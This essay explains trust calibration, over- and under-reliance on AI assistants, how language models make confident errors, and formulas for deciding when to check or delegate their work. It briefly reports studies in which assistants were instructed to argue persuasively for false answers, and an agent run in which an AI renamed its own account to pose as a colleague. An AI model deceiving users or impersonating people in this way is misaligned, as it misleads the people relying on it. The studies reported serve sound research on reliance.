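# Trust and error tolerance in work with AI assistants

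## Trust, reliance and error: the basic ideas

An AI assistant is a program that drafts, summarises, answers questions and carries out tasks at a person's request. Most assistants now run on a large language model, a system that generates text one piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. People who work with an assistant have to decide how far to depend on it, what to check, and what to do when it turns out to be wrong. Psychologists and engineers had already studied such decisions among pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

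Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an assistant to summarize a supply contract of twenty clauses. The summary gets nineteen right but makes a mistake in the one on renewal. The contract renews for another year unless the owner gives ninety days' notice, but the summary gives the notice period as thirty days. That sentence is as clear as the other nineteen. The owner sets a reminder for five weeks before the end date and finds out too late that the firm has committed to another year of supplies.

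### Trust and reliance

The owner believed the summary was sound and acted on it. Trust is a person's belief that the assistant will do a task well enough to depend on, when the person cannot be certain. Reliance is accepting the output, using it, or doing something because of it.

The standard account of how trust and reliance fit together predates language models. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed decades of research on people and machines and defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help with a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because an owner who reads the whole contract anyway doesn't need trust, and neither does one with nothing to lose. Lee and See place trust in a chain from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to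 use it, and the intention becomes behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Strictly, then, trust comes one step after belief. That distinction seldom matters in practice, but the one between trust and behaviour does.

Trust influences how much people rely on a tool, but doesn't fully determine it. People may leave a tool they trust unused because switching it on takes more effort than it saves, or use one they distrust because they have a deadline that night. They can even trust a tool too little and rely on it too much at the same time. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes students who monitored a simulated flight with a computer aid that gave correct instructions 94% of the time. On average, they estimated its accuracy at about 82%. They also knew that their gauges were always right. Yet on the six occasions when the aid's instruction contradicted the gauges, they followed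 the aid about four times.

People often confuse trust with reliance in everyday speech. One participant in a survey by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but lowered the figure to 70 or 80% when the information had to be correct. Higher stakes don't make the assistant less accurate, but they should change how much the person checks its answers, which is a matter of reliance.

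### What it means for trust to be calibrated

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, and distrust to disuse, which is rejecting what automation can do. Lee and See borrow the terms misuse and disuse from Parasuraman and Riley. They illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and disuse with paper-mill operators who turned down automated controllers that could have helped them.

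Work on AI assistants mostly uses the plainer terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, or checking less than the risk warrants. Under-reliance means rejecting or avoiding output that would have improved the result. The firm's owner over-relied on the assistant for clause twenty. If the owner had then stopped using assistants, gone back to skimming contracts alone and missed three clauses in the next one, that would have been under-reliance.

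Calibration depends on what the person is judging. An owner who correctly estimates that the assistant gets about nineteen clauses in twenty right may still misjudge the whole document. If each of twenty clauses has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%.

Lee and See therefore add two properties to calibration. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts a machine almost equally on a task it nearly always gets right and one it often gets wrong has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is correct. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the machine as a whole. For the owner, high specificity would mean trusting the assistant more with the gist of a clause than with dates and cross-references,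 if that is where it makes errors, and revising that judgment when the contract is badly scanned or in another language.

They also name three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine has done so far, process is how it works and whether that suits the task, and purpose is what its designers built it for. Trust tends to hold up when it rests on several of these and can be fragile when it rests on only one. This matters for AI assistants because many users know them only by their past performance. An owner who has seen an assistant write nineteen good clauses, but has no idea how it produced them, has little other reason to trust it when the twentieth fails.

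There is disagreement about when reliance counts as appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, favours a demanding standard, under which the person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this standard, someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying, even though they will score well. The standard suits a laboratory, where the experimenter knows every right answer, but it can be too strict for everyday work. If checking a trivial detail would be more trouble than an error in it, accepting the detail unchecked is sensible, even if it turns out to be wrong. The definition of over-reliance therefore needs its second half, about checking less than the risk warrants, because a person can apply that test before knowing the answer.

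### How a language model goes wrong

Much of this theory grew up around autopilots and industrial controllers. A language model errs differently, in ways that make calibration harder.

An AI assistant asked to summarise the same document twice may get the notice period right once and wrong once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers do not accept such variation in safety-critical work, where flight software, for example, must respond the same way every time. The paper adds that an accuracy figure cannot distinguish a system that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The difference matters because users can learn to work around a fixed weakness. A spreadsheet with a faulty formula gives the same wrong numbers each time, and correcting the formula fixes them. With an assistant, a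 single good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good, and small changes in the wording of a request can also affect the result.

An AI assistant's wrong answers read as well as its right ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". In one test, a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles for a researcher's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong. According to OpenAI, the problem begins in training, where models learn from vast amounts of fluent text that isn't labelled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so the model produces a likely-looking date. Most tests of models then give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", which pushes developers towards models that guess.

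Giving a notice period from a document the user supplied is easier for a model than giving someone's birthday. But a wrong figure appears in the same even prose as a right one, and the model's confidence may not help to tell them apart. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence that models assigned to their correct answers and to their incorrect ones. Readers don't reliably catch the errors either. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks grew denser, and accepted well-formed wrong answers.

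A model can fail at something easy just after doing something hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such capabilities "jagged". Success at a hard task is therefore not a safe sign that an assistant can do an easy one, although people reasonably judge one another that way. A lawyer who can interpret an indemnity clause, for example, can surely count to ninety. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave current models simple questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. People and models often found different kinds of question hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting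 objects was easy for people and hard for models.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and most of the wrong answers involved images, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an assistant will misread a contract. The pattern of errors is more informative. When a leading model got any of four near-identical questions wrong, it usually got only one wrong and answered the other three correctly on every run. Nineteen good clauses from an assistant are therefore some evidence that the twentieth is good, but weaker evidence than if a careful person had written them.

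### Commission and omission, false alarms and misses

Older work by Skitka separates two errors that people make with automated aids. A commission error is following the aid's advice without verifying it, or despite contrary information from other sources. The owner made this error when setting the reminder by the wrong notice period. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. If the summary had also left out a penalty for late payment, and the owner had paid late without knowing about it, that would have been an omission error.

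Omissions in a summary are harder to catch than errors in what it says. The owner can catch the wrong notice period by comparing one sentence of the summary with one clause of the contract, but catching the missing penalty means reading the contract for things the summary lacks, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

False positives and false negatives are a different pair of errors, which can occur in any decision to act or raise an alert. A false positive is acting or alerting without cause, and a false negative is failing to do so when there was cause. If the owner asks the assistant to flag risky clauses, flagging a routine confidentiality clause is a false positive, while failing to flag a clause that exposes the firm to unlimited liability is a false negative. An assistant that flags more readily will usually miss fewer risky clauses but raise more false alarms.

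An assistant's false negative leads to an omission error when the owner, seeing no flag, does not look. Its false positive leads to a commission error when the owner spends a week renegotiating a harmless clause. The owner can catch either mistake, but a false alarm is easier to catch because it shows where to look. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found this imbalance in language models that audit computer code using notes from another program. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, but false alarms never significantly lowered their accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. Although these auditors were models, the reason for the imbalance would seem to apply to people too. False alarms do their damage more slowly and are a frequent cause of disuse, because people stop listening to a tool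 that keeps interrupting them for nothing.

### Two opposite worries

People who write about AI assistants tend to fear either that users will drop a useful tool after its first mistake or that they will accept wrong answers without checking them. Experiments support both fears.

*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites work by Dietvorst and colleagues from 2015 on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgment. It also cites Logg and colleagues, who in 2019 identified conditions under which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Not everyone abandons an algorithm after it errs. Ryser and colleagues asked people how hallucinations had affected their trust in language models, and 49% reported no change, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant loss. These are self-reported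 attitudes and may not match what people went on to do.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that assistants instructed to argue for false answers to scientific questions were very effective at persuading people. External feedback on the assistant's performance reduced the effect but did not remove it. Good performance can also make people careless. A 2016 review quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found more careless errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

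The same group of people can rely on AI too little in some cases and too much in others. In the question-answering experiment *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them. They replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and this second rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. Making the teams more trusting would have recovered some of the missed help but led them to accept more wrong answers, and making them warier would have done the reverse. To reduce both errors, the teams would have needed to get better at telling which answers to doubt.

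## Estimating how reliable an assistant is at a task

To know which answers to doubt, a person needs some idea of how often the assistant gets that kind of task right. Hardly anyone calculates this. People start with a first impression and adjust it as they read and hear about the assistant and watch it succeed and fail.

### First impressions and reports

People can trust a language model before they have seen how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes an experiment in which adults answered a question and then discussed it by text with an advisor, either a language model or another participant. When the advisor argued for the opposite answer in the first conversation, people switched 83% of the time if it was a model and 50% if it was a person. The advisor was right in most of these conversations, so some of this deference was justified.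 But among people whose model advisor was as likely to be wrong as right, 74% still switched to its answer. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' and used mathematics far more often, which may have made the model seem knowledgeable.

Reports can give a number for an assistant's reliability in place of an impression, but they usually give one number for many tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents, assistants that carry out multi-step work on a computer, finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) put the October estimate in its headline. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, led with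 the agents' estimated 79% success rate at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported both the 79% and an estimate of 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

Someone who handed over equal numbers of those last two tasks would see the agents succeed about 52% of the time. Even if the person kept an accurate count, that average would be 27 points too low for the monitoring and 27 points too high for the code.

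Even the separate rates don't generalize well, because they are estimates for tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles that would record a model's strengths and weaknesses. Such a profile would help, but nobody is likely to publish one for a small firm's supply contracts.

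People who have no measure of an assistant's reliability guess from what they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 such judgments. They told people whether one question had been answered correctly, then asked what they now expected on another. People generalised in consistent ways that a computer could predict, but the models' successes did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because people extended their confidence to questions that the model then got wrong. The models in that study are now old, but current ones are still uneven enough to mislead people in the same way.

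### Trust as a running tally

The Beta model gives a simple picture of how trust changes with use. It treats the person as keeping a tally with two entries, a for successes and b for failures. Trust is the successes' share of the total:

trust = a / (a + b)

A success adds a weight w_s to a, and a failure adds a weight w_f to b. The model is named after the Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on a and b and whose average is a/(a + b). The curve shows which success rates the person considers plausible, and it narrows as the tally grows. The starting values of a and b represent what the person believed before the first use.

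Suppose the owner of the small firm starts with a = 8 and b = 2, so that trust is 0.80. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 3 to b, weights chosen only for illustration. One failure raises b to 5, and trust falls to 8/13, or 0.62. After twelve successes, a is 20 and trust is back to 20/25, or 0.80.

A short formula gives the number of successes for any starting level. Trust returns to its old value T when a has grown in the same proportion as b, which takes

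n = (w_f / w_s) × T / (1 − T)

successes. At 0.80 the last fraction is 4, and three times four is twelve. At 0.95 it is 19, so the same failure takes 57 successes to offset. The size of the tally changes how far trust drops, but not how long the return takes. Someone with a = 80 and b = 20 falls only to 0.78 after the failure, because there is so much earlier evidence behind the 0.80, and still needs twelve successes to get back.

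Some of this asymmetry would appear even if the person weighed successes and failures equally. With both weights at 1, a person whose trust is at 0.80 still needs four successes to recover from one failure, the same ratio expected from an assistant that is right four times in five. So a person who loses trust faster than they gain it isn't necessarily judging the assistant unfairly.

Unequal weights do distort trust in the long run. An assistant that is right 90% of the time produces nine successes for each failure. With the illustrative weights, those ten results add 9 to a and 3 to b, so trust settles at 9/12, or 0.75. More experience won't close the gap between 0.75 and 0.9, so the owner will keep turning down help that is better than they believe. The model is also crude because it gives every failure the same weight, whether the task was easy or hard. In addition, a person who keeps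 one tally for all tasks ends up with the misleading average described above.

### What people do when an aid fails

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much a single success or failure changes trust in a computer aid. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures, then saw 40 pairs and picked the picture in each that they had seen before. For each pair, they made a choice, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final choice was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was right.

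Trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct recommendation and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong one. Among trials that differed only in whether the aid was right, the fall was roughly three times the rise.

The Beta model with equal weights for successes and failures would produce about the same ratio, because a person whose trust stands at 75 has three times as far to fall as to climb. The ratio therefore doesn't show that a failure weighs three times as much as a success. The ratings at the end of the 40 trials are better evidence of the weights. They averaged 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70, 80 and 90% of the time. Equal weights would eventually bring the ratings to 70, 80 and 90, and weighting failures three times as heavily would bring them to about 44, 57 and 75. If the ratings can stand in for probabilities, which is a stretch, failures counted for more than successes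 in this experiment, but less than three times as much. Participants ended up somewhat too distrustful of an aid they had watched closely.

Participants' trust also depended partly on how much the aid's advice helped or hurt them. When they had first chosen correctly and the aid then recommended the wrong picture, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed it and by 3.7 if they kept their own answer, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. Correct advice raised trust more when it corrected a person's wrong answer (1.9 points) than when it confirmed a right one (1.2 points). Trust formed this way reflects the user's own performance as well as the aid's.

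The Beta model counts only totals, so its estimate is the same whether two failures come before or after eight successes. People, however, give more weight to what they see first. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, Nourani and colleagues (2021) asked people to check videos of cooks against a set of kitchen rules, with help from a system that handled some rules well and others badly. People who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the system could do.

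Assistants change quickly, which probably makes early impressions of them more harmful. A person who tried a poor assistant two years ago and gave up may still be judging newer ones by it. Someone who began with a good assistant may take a while to notice that it does worse on a new kind of document.

### Learning without the right answers

Yang's participants could work out after every trial whether the aid had been right, but users of AI assistants often can't, since they tend to ask about things they don't already know. The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested how much this difference matters.

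Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, which were hard enough that undergraduates got only about half of them right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The experimenters assigned the advisor a correct or incorrect answer to argue for, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. A "helpful" advisor argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, a "mixed" one in two of them and an "unhelpful" one in none. In the fifth conversation the advisor always argued against the participant's own answer, and the experimenters recorded how many participants switched.

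The 123 undergraduates in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other undergraduates but without that feedback. In both, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not, and gave about half of them a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Its fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so changing that answer was always a mistake. Experiment 4 recruited 263 adults online, who discussed the questions with either a model or another person and always received feedback.

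The table gives the share of participants who switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
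| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people partly learned which advisors to believe. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants changed their answer on the unhelpful model's advice even after seeing it proved wrong four times in a row, although they later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. About 40% would have switched by chance, because people were so unsure of the question. Experiment 3, in which participants had feedback and were also confident of their answer, was the only one where the unhelpful model's success at changing answers fell to a level that chance might explain.

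Without feedback, the advisor's track record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, the unhelpful model persuaded more people than the helpful one, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

People did notice errors. In the early conversations of Experiment 2, they switched to the helpful model's answer in 83% of disagreements and to the unhelpful model's in 53%. Afterwards, they also estimated that the unhelpful model had been wrong more often. Yet by the fifth conversation they were as easy to persuade as everyone else. They had rejected some of its answers without lowering their opinion of its advice in general, which in the Beta model means noticing failures without adding them to b. The experimenters suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but needed someone else's confirmation before concluding that the advisor was unreliable.

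Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, whereas those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder. Confidence made people more resistant to false answers, but 45% of the answers they gave to these questions with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Across all the conversations in Experiment 4, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with human advisors 65%. A good record helped the model but made no significant difference for the human advisors. Participants may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person. But the human advisors were ordinary participants defending an answer that the experimenters had picked for them, and they often defended it badly. Even when the assigned answer was true, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. A good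 record can't do much for an advisor whose explanations sound wrong, so the experiment reveals little about how people would weigh an assistant against a human expert such as their accountant.

The experiments probably overstate how easily an everyday error goes unnoticed. Their advisor was instructed to defend falsehoods, unlike an assistant in ordinary use, whose mistakes may also be less polished. Participants earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations in one sitting. The evidence for the effect of feedback is stronger, because Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and the advisor argued just as deceptively with it as without it.

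### What experienced users do

Programmers get feedback sooner than most people because they can run the code and see whether it works. Their use of coding agents shows how trust can change over hundreds of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action but also offers full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

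More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic's explanation is that people start by approving each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, and later let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. According to Claude's own classification of the sessions, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

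This fits the idea that trust becomes more specific with experience, but other explanations fit too. Anthropic notes that some users may be changing a default setting that never suited them, and that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it, leaving the satisfied users as the experienced group. The figures also measure how people supervised, not how many errors they missed, so an interruption rate of 9% could be excellent or far too low, depending on how often the agent went wrong.

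People may be watching agents least closely on the tasks where agents fail most often. In a separate sample of the individual actions that Claude took for Anthropic's business customers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. In October, the OpenAI agents' success rate was 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, though other agents may differ.

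Users also learn how reliable an assistant is more slowly when they give it long tasks. A day's work delegated as one task yields a single success or failure, while the same day spent on small requests might have yielded thirty. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users giving OpenAI's agent Codex at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

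### A small test on one's own work

A person who doesn't get feedback during the work can arrange some beforehand. The firm's owner could take the supply contracts from the past few years that a lawyer has already reviewed, and list the questions that matter in each: the notice period, the cap on liability, and the penalty for late payment. The owner would write down the answers before showing the assistant any of the contracts, because a fluent reply may otherwise change the owner's mind about the right answer.

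The owner should test the assistant on a typical set of contracts, such as the last twenty the firm signed. Picking the most difficult ones would make the assistant look less reliable than it is in daily use, and picking ones it has already handled well would make it look more reliable. The owner should use the same wording, files and settings as in real work and start a new conversation for each contract. The correct answer to a few of the questions should be "the contract doesn't say", because otherwise an assistant that always gives an answer, even when the contract has none, will score well. Repeating some of the questions on another day will show whether the answers stay the same.

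For each answer, the owner records the type of question, whether the assistant was right, and any mistake it made. An error still counts if the owner would have spotted it anyway. This guards against the habit Yang and colleagues observed of forgiving mistakes that happened to do no harm.

Suppose the assistant gives the right notice period for all twenty contracts. This is encouraging, but it proves less than most people would think. If the assistant's true error rate is e, the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is (1 − e) to the 20th power. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the error rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

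(1 − e)^20 = 0.05, which gives e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

An assistant that makes no mistakes on twenty contracts could still have an error rate as high as about 14%, or one contract in seven. If it makes one mistake among the twenty, the rate could be as high as about 22%.

| Correct answers, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

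The first row shows the risk of splitting results too finely. If the owner divides twenty questions evenly among four types and the assistant gets them all right, each type has only five answers, and the assistant could still be wrong almost half the time on any one type. But combining the types hides the differences the test was meant to find. When time is limited, it makes more sense to test one or two types thoroughly, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm. Twenty questions about a single contract are also weaker evidence than one question about each of twenty contracts, because a bad scan or unusual drafting can affect all the answers about that contract.

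Small tests are much better for identifying a bad assistant than for confirming that one is good. An assistant that gets the notice period wrong in 30% of contracts has less than one chance in a thousand of getting through twenty contracts without an error, but one that gets 5% wrong has about a 36% chance. A test of this size can therefore show that an assistant is unfit for a task, or that it is good enough to use with checks, but not that the checks are unnecessary.

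The owner can add to the record whenever the right answer becomes known later, for instance when the lawyer reads a new contract or a supplier disputes a date. The old results become much less useful when the assistant's developer replaces the underlying model, because the new model may have different weaknesses. The owner should then run the same contracts through the new version and start a new tally.

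## Working out what an error costs

A test on twenty old contracts estimates how often an assistant makes errors, but not how serious they are. A misspelt street name and a wrong notice period each count as one failure, though the first is a brief irritation and the second leaves the firm paying for a year of unwanted supplies. The firm's owner needs to consider both the frequency and the seriousness of errors when deciding how much to check and whether to delegate the task at all.

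### The parts of the cost

The table breaks down the cost of four errors that an assistant might make. The entries describe a typical case, and real ones vary.

| | Typo in an email | Invented citation in a client's report | Deleted customer database | Voting deadline given too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Almost none | Lost credibility, perhaps a wrong decision | Lost records and sales | A lost vote |
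| Chance of noticing | High | Low, unless someone looks up the source | Near certain | Low until the deadline has passed |
| Time until noticed | Seconds | Days to years | Minutes to hours | Too long |
| Reversible? | Yes | Partly | Only with a backup | No |
| Repair work | Seconds | Finding a real source, or dropping the claim | Hours or days | None possible |
| Who bears it | The writer | The writer and the client | The firm and its customers | The voter |
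| Later loss of use | None | Some | Possibly total | None, if the voter never learns the cause |

How much of an error's harm happens depends on how likely someone is to notice it and how soon. Some errors do damage at a steady rate. A wrong price in an online shop loses money on every sale until someone corrects it. Others do nothing for months and then do all their damage at once. The owner who believed that thirty days' notice was enough could have corrected the mistake for free 91 days before the contract ended, but at 89 days the firm was already committed to another year.

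Questions about voting often have the same kind of cutoff, after which an error can't be corrected. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put common voters' questions about ten US states to six chatbot models (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They judged 29% of the English answers to be flawed. About 12% were outdated or wrong, and the other flawed answers left something out. Meta's model twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. A voter who went to the polls on that date would have been too late to vote.

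The incomplete answers could do just as much harm. The graders called an answer incomplete when its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or cast a ballot that officials would reject. Some of the omissions were less serious. The researchers chose states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the rates are probably higher than for the country as a whole.

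An AI agent's mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace what went wrong in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough because the model was highly confident in fewer than half of its records. But a person who checks only the finished work will often find that the agent built most of it on an early mistake.

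Undoing an agent's mistake can take more than restoring the agent to an earlier state. In one log that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have cleared its false belief but left the account with the wrong name. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

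An assistant's errors can harm people other than the person who chose to rely on it. Some of the chatbots in the voting study wrongly suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot. Some states restrict this and can impose criminal penalties, so a neighbour who never used the chatbot might be penalised for helping. The errors also affected some users more than others. Only 55% of the answers in Spanish were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English.

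When an error makes someone stop using an assistant, the help they miss afterward is easy to overlook because nobody records it. Suppose an assistant saves someone ten minutes a week, and they stop using it for six months after a bad error. They miss out on about 260 minutes of saved time, which could well be more than they lost from the error itself. This counts as a loss only if the assistant was still worth using. If the error revealed a danger that the person had underestimated, stopping was the right decision.

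### When a check pays for itself

A person who can estimate these parts can work out how much checking is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a piece of output contains an error, and d the probability that a check finds the error if there is one. An error costs c_missed if it goes undetected and c_caught if the check finds it. The check itself costs k, whether or not there is an error. All costs have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of the person's time.

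Without a check, the expected cost of error is

p × c_missed

With a check, it is

k + p × [d × c_caught + (1 − d) × c_missed]

The check pays when the second amount is smaller than the first. Subtracting one from the other leaves

k < p × d × (c_missed − c_caught)

The right-hand side is the saving from catching an error, multiplied by the chance that there is an error and the check catches it. c_missed is an average, because an error the check misses may still be found later, at low or high cost.

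Suppose the assistant makes an error 2% of the time, a check finds 80% of errors, and correcting one takes five minutes. If a missed error wastes 240 minutes, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 235, or about 3.8 minutes, and is worth doing if it takes less time than that. If a missed error wastes only ten minutes, the same check saves about five seconds, which is less time than it takes to find the page to check against.

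| Cost of a missed error | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 1 hour | 53 seconds |
| 4 hours | 3.8 minutes |
| A 40-hour week | 38 minutes |

The assistant is equally reliable in every row, so its error rate alone isn't enough to decide how much to check. In the earlier example, the twenty-clause summary had an error rate of 5% per clause. If comparing a clause with the original takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile wherever a missed error would take at least 50 minutes more to deal with than a caught one. Errors in the notice period or the cap on liability would easily exceed that threshold. An error in the invoice address probably wouldn't, because a phone call would fix it.

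The error rate p is usually uncertain. After twenty contracts without an error, the assistant's true rate could still be as high as 14%, and at that rate the 3.8-minute check would be worth 26 minutes. Overestimating the rate wastes some minutes on unnecessary checks, but underestimating it could leave the firm bound by a bad contract. That is a good reason to assume the higher rate for serious errors until more results come in.

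People are more likely to misjudge d, the chance that a check catches the error. Rereading the contract summary can reveal a clumsy sentence, but not that "thirty" should be "ninety", because thirty is consistent with the rest of the summary. For that error d is close to zero, so even a half-minute reread wastes time, and it may still leave the reader more confident.

Repeating a check brings smaller returns. In the example with the 240-minute loss, the first check leaves an error in 0.4% of outputs, so a second, equally good check would save an average of only 45 seconds per output. Even that estimate is optimistic, because errors that survive the first check tend to be hard to see.

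Checks can also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly casts doubt on a correct answer with probability f, and settling the doubt costs c_false, the condition becomes

k < p × d × (c_missed − c_caught) − (1 − p) × f × c_false

With f at 5% and c_false at ten minutes, the last term is about half a minute. The check that was worth 3.8 minutes without this term is now worth 3.3. The check that was worth five seconds would now waste time even if it were instantaneous.

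The result also depends on whose lost time c_missed includes. If the person doing the checking bears only a tenth of the 240-minute loss, the check is worth 18 seconds to them and 3.8 minutes to everyone together. An employee who skips it may be acting sensibly from their own point of view. A manager who wants the longer check has to allow time for it or make the employee responsible for more of the loss.

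The rule uses average losses, which suits someone who faces many small risks. A 2% chance of losing 240 minutes and a 0.002% chance of losing 240,000 minutes, about two years of work, both average 4.8 minutes. Most people would spend more than 4.8 minutes to avoid the second risk, for the same reason that they insure their houses. When an error could ruin the firm or do something irreversible to another person, the rule gives only the minimum time that a check is worth.

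### Whether to delegate at all

Checking is only one of the costs of delegating. The person also has to explain the task and read the result, which together cost r. Delegating makes sense when

r + k + p × [d × c_caught + (1 − d) × c_missed] < t + e

where t is the time the person would take to do the task alone and e is the expected cost of their own mistakes. If the person doesn't plan to check, k and d are zero.

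Suppose the owner needs 30 minutes to summarise a contract, and three minutes to ask the assistant for a summary and read it. With a two-minute check and the same figures as before, delegating takes about six minutes, including the expected time lost to errors. Doing it alone takes at least 30 minutes, so the owner should delegate.

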